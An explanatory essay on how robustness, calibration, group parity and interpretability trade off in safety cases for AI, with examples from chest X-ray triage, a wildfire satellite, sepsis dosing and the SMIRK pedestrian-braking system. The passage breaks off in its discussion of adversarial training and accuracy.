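# Trade-offs among robustness, calibration, group parity and interpretability in safety cases for AI

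## The four properties, and what a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and engineers are now adapting them to AI systems whose errors can injure people. Much of the argument about such a system depends on four properties of its model. Robustness means the model keeps working when its inputs change. Calibration means its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Group parity means it serves different groups of people equally well. Interpretability means the people who rely on it can understand why it gives a particular output. Improving one property can weaken another, so developers often have to accept less of one and defend that decision to a regulator.

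### An X-ray triage model at work

In January 2025 a public clinic in Singapore began running its chest X-rays through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial AI product, before a radiologist reported on them. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement. Films the software marked abnormal went to the radiologists for a same-day report. Films it marked normal went first to the clinic doctor, who could send the patient home, and the radiologist's report followed by the next day. Doctors could override the software in either direction. To miss fewer sick patients, the clinic had lowered the threshold for marking a film abnormal from 0.15 to 0.10. At that setting the software caught 93.2% of abnormal films (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 71.7% of normal ones (its specificity).

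Over ten weeks in mid-2025 the software flagged 410 of 587 films, or 69.8%, which is too many for a flag to be much use in setting priorities. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their tested values, about 64% of the films would have to be truly abnormal to produce that many flags. That is possible but surprising, because Kuang and colleagues describe primary care as a setting where many chest X-rays show nothing important. The software may instead have raised more false alarms in daily use than in testing. High sensitivity brings some false alarms in any case. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, Castilla, D’Amorim and colleagues (2025) tested a Brazilian product at a hospital that had supplied none of its training data, and the decision rules with sensitivity above 0.92 had specificity below 0.69.

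A tool like this can fail a patient in several different ways. The clinic may buy a new X-ray machine whose images the model reads badly. The model may give a film of a collapsed lung a 2% chance of disease, so nobody looks again until the next day. It may miss disease more often in women than in men, even though its overall figures are excellent. Or it may make an ordinary mistake, and the doctor cannot tell from a coloured heat map that the model should be overruled.

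### Robustness

The word "robustness" is of little use until one specifies what changes. An attack is a deliberate alteration of the input. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, gives the usual formula. Take an input x with correct answer y, and a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for

x† = the x′ within distance ε of x that makes L(x′, y) largest.

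When ε is small, a person may see no difference between x and x†. In adversarial training, the developer defends the model by computing x† for the training inputs and training the model on the results.

Corruptions are accidental damage, such as heavy image compression or lost contrast. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it meets in use, such as when a hospital has different patients or machines. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 image classifiers and measures the three separately, dividing accuracy on the changed images by accuracy on the clean ones. A model that gets 80% right on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones scores 0.75. The division keeps a model from looking more robust merely because it is more accurate on clean images.

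Distribution shift is a routine concern for hospitals. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran one product, at its factory threshold, on films from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its sensitivity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) ranged from 69% to 91%, and they decline to name a cause. The hospitals had different X-ray machines, but their patients also differed. Effusions appeared in 4.3% of films at one hospital and 32.9% at another. The hospital with the 4.3% rate had only 13 cases, so one or two misses would change its measured sensitivity a lot.

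*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a system's F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.653 when it went into use at a hospital. Part of the fall may be due to the lower share of abnormal films at the hospital, which was 27.9%, compared with 48.4% in the training data. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and when disease is rarer, a larger share of alarms is false even if the model reads each film as well as before.

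Sometimes, though, the model has learned the wrong thing. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model can score well by detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier test in which a model's AUC was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on X-rays without. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The model did worse on the group that includes untreated patients, whom triage is meant to find.

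### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among all the films to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% show disease. The common yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the model's n predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (bin size / n) × |accuracy − mean confidence|.

Here is an invented example with 100 films and three bins:

| Confidence | Films | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of films × gap |
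|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.065, so confidence differs from accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but these errors don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Hesse and colleagues combine ECE with a variant that adapts the bins to the data. Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty in a different way, by outputting a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability.

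A model with a low ECE can still make dangerous mistakes. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two models on films from Stanford and tested them on films from Boston, where AUC dropped by 7 to 13 points. For collapsed lung, one model's ECE on the Boston films was 0.022, yet its mean confidence in its wrong answers was 0.833. Collapsed lung is uncommon, so confident, correct "no" answers presumably dominate the average and the errors have little effect on it.

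Zhang and colleagues then tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data. They fitted it on Stanford films and applied it to Boston films. ECE stayed roughly the same, but confidence on wrong answers rose for both models and both diseases they studied. The fit used only 202 films, so a different sample might have given a different correction, but ECE would still be a weak safety measure on its own.

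### Group parity

Measures of group parity start from a two-by-two table of outcomes, one for each group:

| | Model flags the film | Model passes the film |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Disease absent | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN), and the false-negative rate is 1 − sensitivity, or FN / (TP + FN). Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), and the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity, or FP / (TN + FP). The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the disease, (TP + FN) / n.

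Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group, (TP + FP) / n. Equal opportunity holds when sensitivity is the same in each group. Calibration within groups holds when scores match the actual rate of disease in each group. For example, of films scored at 80%, 80% show disease among women and 80% among men. Evaluators can check this by comparing the scores in each band with the share of patients in that band who are ill, separately for each group. At a single threshold, the nearest equivalent is the positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who are ill.

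These criteria come apart easily. Take two invented groups of 1,000 patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| TP, FN | 160, 40 | 80, 20 |
| FP, TN | 80, 720 | 90, 810 |
| Share flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity, and a flag is weaker evidence of disease in group B. Yet the model recognises illness as well in one group as in the other, and the same is true of health. Demographic parity is often a poor target for a diagnostic tool. To reach it here, the clinic would have to flag more healthy people in B or clear more sick people in A.

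In screening, the most serious error is sending a sick person home, so *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares false-negative rates, which amounts to testing equal opportunity. The main model studied, CheXzero, learned from X-rays without disease labels. It matched or beat radiologists on overall detection of three conditions, but its gaps between groups were wider than theirs, and it missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. On Spanish X-rays, 31 of 48 findings showed a gap between women and men of more than 5 percentage points. The closest comparison with radiologists used 666 images, which leaves few in each group after splitting by sex and race, though the model's own gaps also appeared in far larger collections.

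Some papers report "fairness" without measuring it on people. Hesse and colleagues, for example, use class balance, which is how evenly a model performs across object categories.

### Interpretability

Some models are readable by design. A person can follow a shallow decision tree from one question to the next, or see the weight that a linear model puts on each measurement. Nobody can do this with the deep networks that analyse X-rays, so developers use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input and presents the weights as the explanation. Other methods overlay a heat map on the X-ray. Unlike the rules or weights of a readable model, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about how the model works.

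The Singapore doctors found the heat map helpful when it marked a single spot, but when many areas lit up, one of them was left "scratching my head". Not knowing when to overrule a machine can lead to errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures measure deference to supposed AI advice, not the performance of any real product.

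Explanations may help with this. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists who saw explanations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8% on chest X-rays, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges that explanations can also promote overreliance, but argues that this risk is not unique to them.

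No single measure of interpretability is generally accepted, because the outcomes one might measure do not always improve together. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations, and grouped the outcomes into understanding, trust, diagnostic accuracy, usefulness, preference and safety. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured it, but more trust is not an improvement when the model is wrong. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers, and of those, two found a benefit and two found harm. Another obstacle is that a score for a post-hoc explanation depends as much on the explanation method as on the model, which is why Hesse and colleagues left explainability out of their comparison.

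### Safety cases

An ECE of 0.065 can't be judged safe or unsafe until somebody works out how it affects patients. A safety case connects the two through a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that using this triage tool at this clinic does not dangerously delay treatment for collapsed lungs. The evidence would include test results and incident records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. The developer derives safety requirements from each hazard, such as the software passing a collapsed lung as normal. These requirements are testable conditions, such as a minimum sensitivity for men and for women on films from the clinic's own machines. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places such requirements within an argument about the whole system and its ethics, and their AMLAS method covers the model's part.

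Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard under which a safety case covers "a specific application in a specific operating environment". Those conditions make up the operating domain, which for the Singapore clinic would include the machines, the mix of patients and a radiologist's second reading of every film by the next day. If the clinic changes the scanner or drops the second reading, the old evidence no longer supports the claim.

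Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. According to Habli and colleagues, the industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as regulators moved from prescribing precautions to setting goals. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, illustrates the difference with factory law. One rule forbade using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. Another required only that dangerous machinery be "securely fenced", and let the owner decide how. Under a goal-setting rule like the second, the owner has to show that the chosen means are good enough, and a safety case does this for a whole installation.

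In 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men on a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's inquiry called for each offshore installation to have an accepted safety case before it operated (Oil & Gas Journal, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). Regulations from 1992 implemented some of the inquiry's main recommendations (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). The approach also spread to railways and, more recently, to high-rise housing.

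It is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Wilkinson describes an operator who, while preparing one, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. But Wilkinson also reports poor installations with flattering safety cases, and insists on a competent, independent regulator with the power to stop the activity. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence of effectiveness is lacking and that preparing a safety case can become mere paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this failing.

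### Three kinds of conflict

When two properties conflict in a safety case, the right response depends on why they conflict. Some conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. If base rates differ, as in groups A and B above, no model that raises false alarms can equalise sensitivity, false-positive rate and positive predictive value at once. More data will not help, so the developer has to choose which equality matters most for this use and justify the choice.

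Other conflicts are side effects of a particular technique. Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but Cresswell notes that it also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and widens performance gaps between classes. This does not prove that robustness and parity are incompatible, since Cresswell also cites work in which carefully chosen interventions supported both. A developer who blames a trade-off should therefore first show what happened with other techniques.

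The remaining conflicts come from competition for limited data, model capacity or effort. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' test sets, only 4 of the 10,970 films from one make of scanner showed a collapsed lung. Nobody can check calibration for that scanner on four cases, let alone for men and women separately, and collecting more films for it takes time away from closing other gaps. Extra data can ease these conflicts. Hesse and colleagues found that larger training sets improved most of the qualities they measured, although Transformers, a common network design, became easier to attack. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, pretraining on synthetic X-rays narrowed the gap in missed disease between groups by 19.3% on average and raised AUC by 6.5%, though on the Boston films the uncertainty ranges for the gap before and after pretraining overlap.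 British safety case regimes require operators to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account. By that standard, a shortage of films excuses a weak result only if the cost of getting more would have been out of all proportion to the risk.

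## How a safety case combines the four properties

A safety case reveals a conflict between two properties only if it contains a requirement for both. If a developer sets no requirement for calibration, for example, the case won't show that calibration conflicts with another property. How requirements get into the case therefore largely determines which trade-offs anyone has to defend.

### From a hazard to a claim

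Habli and colleagues use a wildfire alert system as an example. A satellite takes pictures of a region in several wavelengths, a neural network on board looks for fires, and the satellite sends the location of any fire to a ground station. There are two hazards. The emergency services may miss a fire, or they may send crews to a fire that doesn't exist and have none left for a real one. Four system requirements follow from these:

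| Hazard | System requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate an active fire within 200 m of its true position |
| Missed fire | Alert the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting |
| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area |
| False alarm | Raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month |

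The example ends with the system requirements, so the further numbers used here are invented. The developer must then work out what the network itself has to achieve. Suppose the radio link loses 1% of alerts. To identify 95% of fires overall, the network has to find 0.95 / 0.99 of them, or about 96%. If it examines 100,000 fire-free image tiles a month, a limit of 52 false alarms a month allows a false-positive rate of at most 0.052%. The three-hour limit depends mostly on the orbit. If the satellite passes over twice a day, no network can detect a fire that starts just after a pass until the next picture, hours later.

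Suppose the developer then tests the network on 2,000 fires it has never seen, and it finds 1,940 of them, or 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96.2% to 97.7%. The developer can then claim that the network finds at least 96% of fires in this region, but must also explain why the test fires resemble the ones the satellite will observe. If they were all large forest fires on clear days, the test would not support the claim, even though the arithmetic is correct.

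Habli and colleagues also describe a medical case in which the chain runs all the way to a measured result. A model learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can harm the patient, and the model recommended a large change (more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute) in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers gave the model the change in dose as an input and added a penalty to its training loss:

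λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

The penalty is zero for small changes and grows with large ones, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 8% of cases, still well above the clinicians' rate. This figure does not measure whether the new model treats sepsis as well as the old one did.

### What counts as a safety requirement

The sepsis developers followed AMLAS, the University of York's method for the model's part of a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which ends with a written piece of the argument:

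1. **Scoping.** The developer decides which system requirements the model has to help meet, allowing for backup components and human checks.
2. **Safety requirements.** The developer turns these into testable conditions on the model. Experts or simulations then check that a model meeting the conditions would do what the system needs.
3. **Data management.** The team gathers data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and splits it into separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
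4. **Model learning.** The developers train several candidates, select one and record why.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen, or prove properties of it mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model, tests the whole system and documents the errors to expect.

The team can return to earlier stages. For example, if the model fails on images taken in bright sunlight, the team may collect more of them.

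The second stage always produces requirements for performance and for robustness. A performance requirement might be to detect a person in a given area with at least 93% accuracy, and a robustness requirement might be to maintain that accuracy across a range of lighting conditions. Both must concern outputs that can contribute to a hazard, because a general accuracy score weights all mistakes equally, even though misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

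Any other property becomes a safety requirement only if it affects the safety of the model's output. This rule also applies to security, so a developer can leave out robustness to attacks after arguing that attacks don't matter for the use in question.

Under this rule, some measures of group parity count as safety requirements and others don't. If a triage model misses collapsed lungs more often in women, women come to harm, so sensitivity by sex belongs among the safety requirements. Demographic parity generally doesn't, because flagging equal shares of two groups doesn't by itself protect patients. AMLAS has no separate category for parity. Hawkins and colleagues list differences between patients of different ethnicity among the variations that a robust model should handle, and they treat the balance between men and women as a matter of data quality. Their example is a DeepMind model for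 detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

Treating parity as a kind of robustness tends to produce a minimum performance level for each group but no limit on the gap between groups. If the minimum sensitivity is 93%, a model that catches 99% of cases in men and 94% in women passes, and so does one that catches 94% in both. On safety grounds the unequal model is better, since it misses fewer cases in men and no more in women. Anyone who objects to the gap itself needs an argument from justice, which AMLAS doesn't contain.

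Interpretability counts as a safety requirement when someone's understanding helps prevent harm. If a safety case relies on the doctors at the Singapore clinic to catch the X-ray software's mistakes, the developer has to show that they can, and explanations may help. An emergency brake acts before the driver could read an explanation, so the driver's understanding does little for safety. Hawkins and colleagues note that interpretability may be crucial to whether people accept a system, but under their rule acceptance isn't enough to make it a safety requirement.

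Calibration fits naturally among the performance requirements if anyone uses the model's confidence as a probability. A dispatcher who weighs a 60% chance of fire against the risk of sending out the last available crew needs that 60% to be accurate. If software only compares the score with a cut-off tuned on test data, calibration matters much less.

### Ethical, system and model arguments

The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) places AMLAS at the bottom of a larger structure. The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Its outline comes from the PRAISE pattern, which includes a place for justifying trade-offs. The system argument beneath it covers the hazards, the system's behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, and protections such as human oversight and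 runtime monitors. The model argument, one level further down, shows that the model meets the requirements passed down from the system argument. General-purpose models, whose developers don't know the eventual use, have a separate model argument.

The four properties end up in different parts of this structure:

| Property | Ethical argument | System argument | Model argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | | Behaviour outside the operating domain | Results on changed inputs |
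| Calibration | | Whether people rely on the model too much or too little | A performance measure, if anyone uses the confidence |
| Group parity | Who bears the risks and who benefits | | Balance of the data, results by group |
| Interpretability | Whether explanations suit their audience | Whether human oversight works | Explanations of outputs |

Where calibration belongs in a safety case depends on who uses the confidence score. Group parity appears in two widely separated parts of the case. An ethicist may write the claim about justice while an engineer measures sensitivity for each group, and the claim is only as strong as its link to those measurements.

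Researchers have written argument patterns for single properties, which are reusable outlines that a developer fills in. Ward and Habli published one for interpretability in 2020, in which the developer has to show that the explanation method and its format suit the audience, the setting and the moment of use. A heat map might suit a radiologist reviewing films at a desk but not a nurse in an emergency. Habli and colleagues suggest judging explanations by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. By these maxims, an explanation should contain enough information, be true, be relevant to the decision and be clear.

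Hawkins and colleagues propose a test of this kind for a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. The system draws a map of the retina as a step towards its diagnosis, and the testers would show clinicians the map without the diagnosis to see whether they can interpret it. The test would not measure whether clinicians would overrule a wrong diagnosis, which matters more for safety.

Fairness has a broader literature. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, extend the safety-case method to goals such as fairness and explainability. They complain that audits and documentation tools often arrive too late to change how a team works. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, apply the method to a model that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are at risk of high blood pressure. The top claim is that the system is fair. Narrower claims support it, such as that the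 system does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients, and evidence supports those claims in turn. The claims cover the project from planning to the model's retirement.

The diabetes model shows why a parity test at the end of development may come too late. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. If the selection favoured patients with full records, it would have removed many who rarely see a doctor, and no parity test on the remaining records could reveal this. Kaas and colleagues also accept meeting records as evidence that a suitably diverse team designed the system. Such records show that the team consulted people, but a developer would still have to measure whether the model misses more disease in one group than in another.

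### SMIRK, a complete example

Complete safety cases for machine-learning components are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the object passes both checks and meets a few simple rules, the car brakes.

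The system exists only in a simulator, and its operating domain is tiny, limited to a rural road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The central claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements in that domain. The component must not miss pedestrians or cause "ghost braking", which is hard braking for something that isn't a pedestrian.

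Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

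The pedestrian detector exceeds the limit on false detections when used by itself. Adding the anomaly detector brings them within the limit but makes the system miss more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues then ran the whole system through simulated encounters. In each of 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, the car started braking at the first possible moment, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and braking reduced the car's speed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking. In the scenarios with cones, cubes and other objects, the car never braked.

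SMIRK covers the four properties unevenly. The robustness requirements deal with a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. They exclude attacks because ISO 21448, the car-safety standard the project followed, excludes them. (ISO/PAS 8800 has since added guidance specific to AI.) None of the performance or robustness requirements concerns calibration. The software only compares the detector's confidence with a cut-off of 0.448, which the developers chose to limit false detections. The networks also produce no explanations. Borg and colleagues treat interpretability as something the safety case's assessors need, so they chose a simple measure of accuracy.

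They gave fairness high priority and treated it mainly as a question of data. They required a balance of sexes and ages, and reported results separately for men, women and children. A limit on the gap between groups would have been useful, but they set none. In their published counts, adding the anomaly detector increased missed pedestrians from 4,255 to 7,017. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were of men, 203 of children and 13 of women.

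The extra misses of men may have little to do with sex. All the "men" in the test images are one simulated construction worker, and all the "women" are one figure in business clothes. The anomaly detector was trained on three other figures, none of them a construction worker, so this one probably looked unlike its training data. The extra misses all happened within 50 m of the car. Subtracting the misses of the other two test figures leaves at least 2,591 misses of the worker at that range. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in roughly 29,000 images at that range, which makes the miss rate about 9%. The limit is 7%, but it applies to all pedestrians combined, and their combined rate is well below it. Borg and colleagues checked one group separately against the limits. They chose children, as the most troublesome group, and children passed.

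### Where conflicts hide

SMIRK's results also show how a safety case could omit a conflict. Suppose one team wrote the branch on missed pedestrians and cited the 0.18% miss rate of the pedestrian detector alone, while another wrote the branch on false detections and cited the 0.015% rate of the system with the anomaly detector. Both figures are correct and meet their requirements by a wide margin, but neither version of the system achieves both. Borg and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two versions side by side.

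The same thing can happen with thresholds and datasets. A hospital supplier could report sensitivity at a low threshold and specificity at a high one. It could also report robustness for an adversarially trained model and calibration for the version before that training. Even when the model version and threshold stay the same, results at one level of difficulty may not carry over to another. Habli and colleagues describe a comparison of image classifiers in which the best model changed as the haze in the images got thicker.

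A safety case can also apply a limit that differs from its written requirement. Under SMIRK's requirement, the detector may miss the pedestrian in more than one frame in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, the failure rate is 2.3%, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. One of the two limits may be a mistake.

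Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point to two further causes. First, different teams can mean different things by a "robustness claim", so a reader may mistake evidence of robustness to blurred images for evidence of robustness to attacks. Second, when a product depends on another company's model, that company may update the model without notice, and all earlier test results then apply to a version no longer in use.

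The obvious safeguard is to fix one configuration and run every test on it. The safety case should list the model version, threshold, added components and dataset for each result, and developers should recheck all four properties if any of these changes. This takes more work than letting each team test its own branch, but it is necessary to show that one system has all the properties claimed.

### Confidence and doubt

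A safety case needs an argument that its evidence is trustworthy, as well as an argument that the system is safe. Habli and colleagues do this with confidence arguments attached to particular points in the main argument. In the wildfire example, one would explain why the four requirements are sufficient, and another might explain why the developers believe they have found all the hazards.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give the example of a drone whose safety case contains the claim that its battery has enough charge for the flight. The defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The developer then has to supply evidence that the monitor is accurate, or weaken the claim. Gohar and colleagues sorted defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories. Six is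 a small sample, and the categories overlap, but several of the types would help with the four properties:

- **Data drift:** conditions change after the test, which threatens claims about robustness and calibration.
- **Inadequate metrics:** the measure leaves out something that matters, as SMIRK's pooled miss rate leaves out the construction worker.
- **Fallacy of composition:** someone assumes that what is true of the parts is true of the whole, for instance that a system is safe because each branch of its safety case passed.

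Some researchers want to quantify the confidence that a safety case justifies. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares methods in which the user rates each piece of evidence and software carries the ratings up the argument to the top claim. Diemert and Weber estimate that this would take 13 to 26 hours for a case with about 350 elements, assuming an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. That average seems optimistic for evidence such as a clinical trial. The six published cases they used to determine typical sizes contained an average of 99 defeaters.

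The numbers go wrong if the calculation treats related evidence as independent. The chance that two tests both mislead is

P(A misleads) × P(B misleads, given that A does),

and one can replace the second factor with plain P(B misleads) only if the tests are independent. Suppose two tests support the same claim and each has about a 10% chance of misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%. Now suppose they use the same X-rays. There is a 5% chance that the X-rays are unrepresentative, which ruins both tests, and each test has a further 5% chance of going wrong for its own reasons. The chance that both mislead is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 5.2%, which is five times as high.

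When a case needs every branch to hold, multiplying the branches' confidence levels can instead give too low a figure. Four independent branches with 90% confidence each give 0.9⁴, or 66%. If all four depend on the same dataset and would either all hold or all fail, the right figure could be close to 90%. Either way, the developer has to know what the branches share. In SMIRK, the results on missed pedestrians, false detections and differences between groups all come from three simulated pedestrians walking through one simulated landscape. If the simulator makes pedestrians easier to see than they are on a real road, all of those results are too optimistic.

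### Do safety cases work?

Critics of safety cases, including the engineers Nancy Leveson and Patrick Graydon, object that there is little evidence that the method works. Habli and colleagues agree, and add that organisations adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible. Leveson has also argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

The Nimrod crash, which killed 14 people, is the standard example. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years. Gohar and colleagues list the same reasoning as a fallacy. In their example, someone considers a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well.

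Habli and colleagues reply that the value of a safety case lies in a way of thinking, in which developers continually and openly examine the risks. On this view, the Nimrod's safety case failed because the people involved produced the document without doing that thinking. That may well be true, but it is hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the wrong mindset rather than on the method.

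Searching for defeaters is a more concrete answer to Leveson, since it assigns someone to attack the case. It still depends on how imaginative and independent that person is, and the Nimrod's reviewers could presumably have filled in a list of defeaters as carelessly as they did the rest of their work. Publishing the case lets more people look for defeaters. Borg and colleagues released SMIRK's requirements, data and test counts, so any reader can find the missed construction worker and the 1% limit that became 3%. Few developers do this, and for most safety cases the regulator may be the only outsider who sees them.

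## Robustness against accuracy and group parity

SMIRK's developers left attacks out of their safety case. A developer who includes them will probably turn to adversarial training. This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and widens gaps between classes, which affects users even if nobody attacks the system.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the model weights θ that give the lowest average loss over n training examples. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the limit ε:

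minimise over θ: (1/n) × sum over i of [max over x′ within ε of xᵢ of L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ)].

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. One training step goes like this:

1. The program takes 128 photographs and adds a little random noise to each, staying within the limit.
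2. It works out how the loss depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the limit, then repeats the move and the correction until it has made ten moves.
4. It computes the loss on the altered photographs and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

This takes eleven gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The ten moves only approximate the worst case, so a model that withstands them can still fail against a better attack. Researchers therefore usually report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

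### The loss of ordinary accuracy

In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues argued that for some kinds of data, robustness and accuracy conflict however good the training is. A model can gain accuracy by combining many weak clues, but an attacker can reverse those clues with small changes to the input.

In an example with invented numbers, an input belongs to one of two classes and contains one strong clue, worth +1 or −1, that points to the right class 95% of the time. It also contains 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the right class. A single weak clue is right about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the 0.03 shift makes it right 99.9% of the time.

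An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can shift the weak clues from 0.03 on the right side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue barely changes, so a robust model has to ignore the weak clues, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no model can avoid this trade-off. In the example, any model with 99% accuracy on clean inputs gets at most 19% right under attack.

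Kamalika Chaudhuri and colleagues replied in 2020 that in common image collections, images from different classes differ by much more than twice the usual attack limit, so a model could in principle classify every image correctly under any change within that limit. On this view, the lost accuracy is a side effect of current training methods and limited data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that training on additional unlabelled data has eased the trade-off, which supports this view. But the reply shows only that a good model exists, not that training on the available images would find it.

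In practice, developers still pay. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models, all published by 2024, with undefended ones. These are the averages for three of the four benchmarks:

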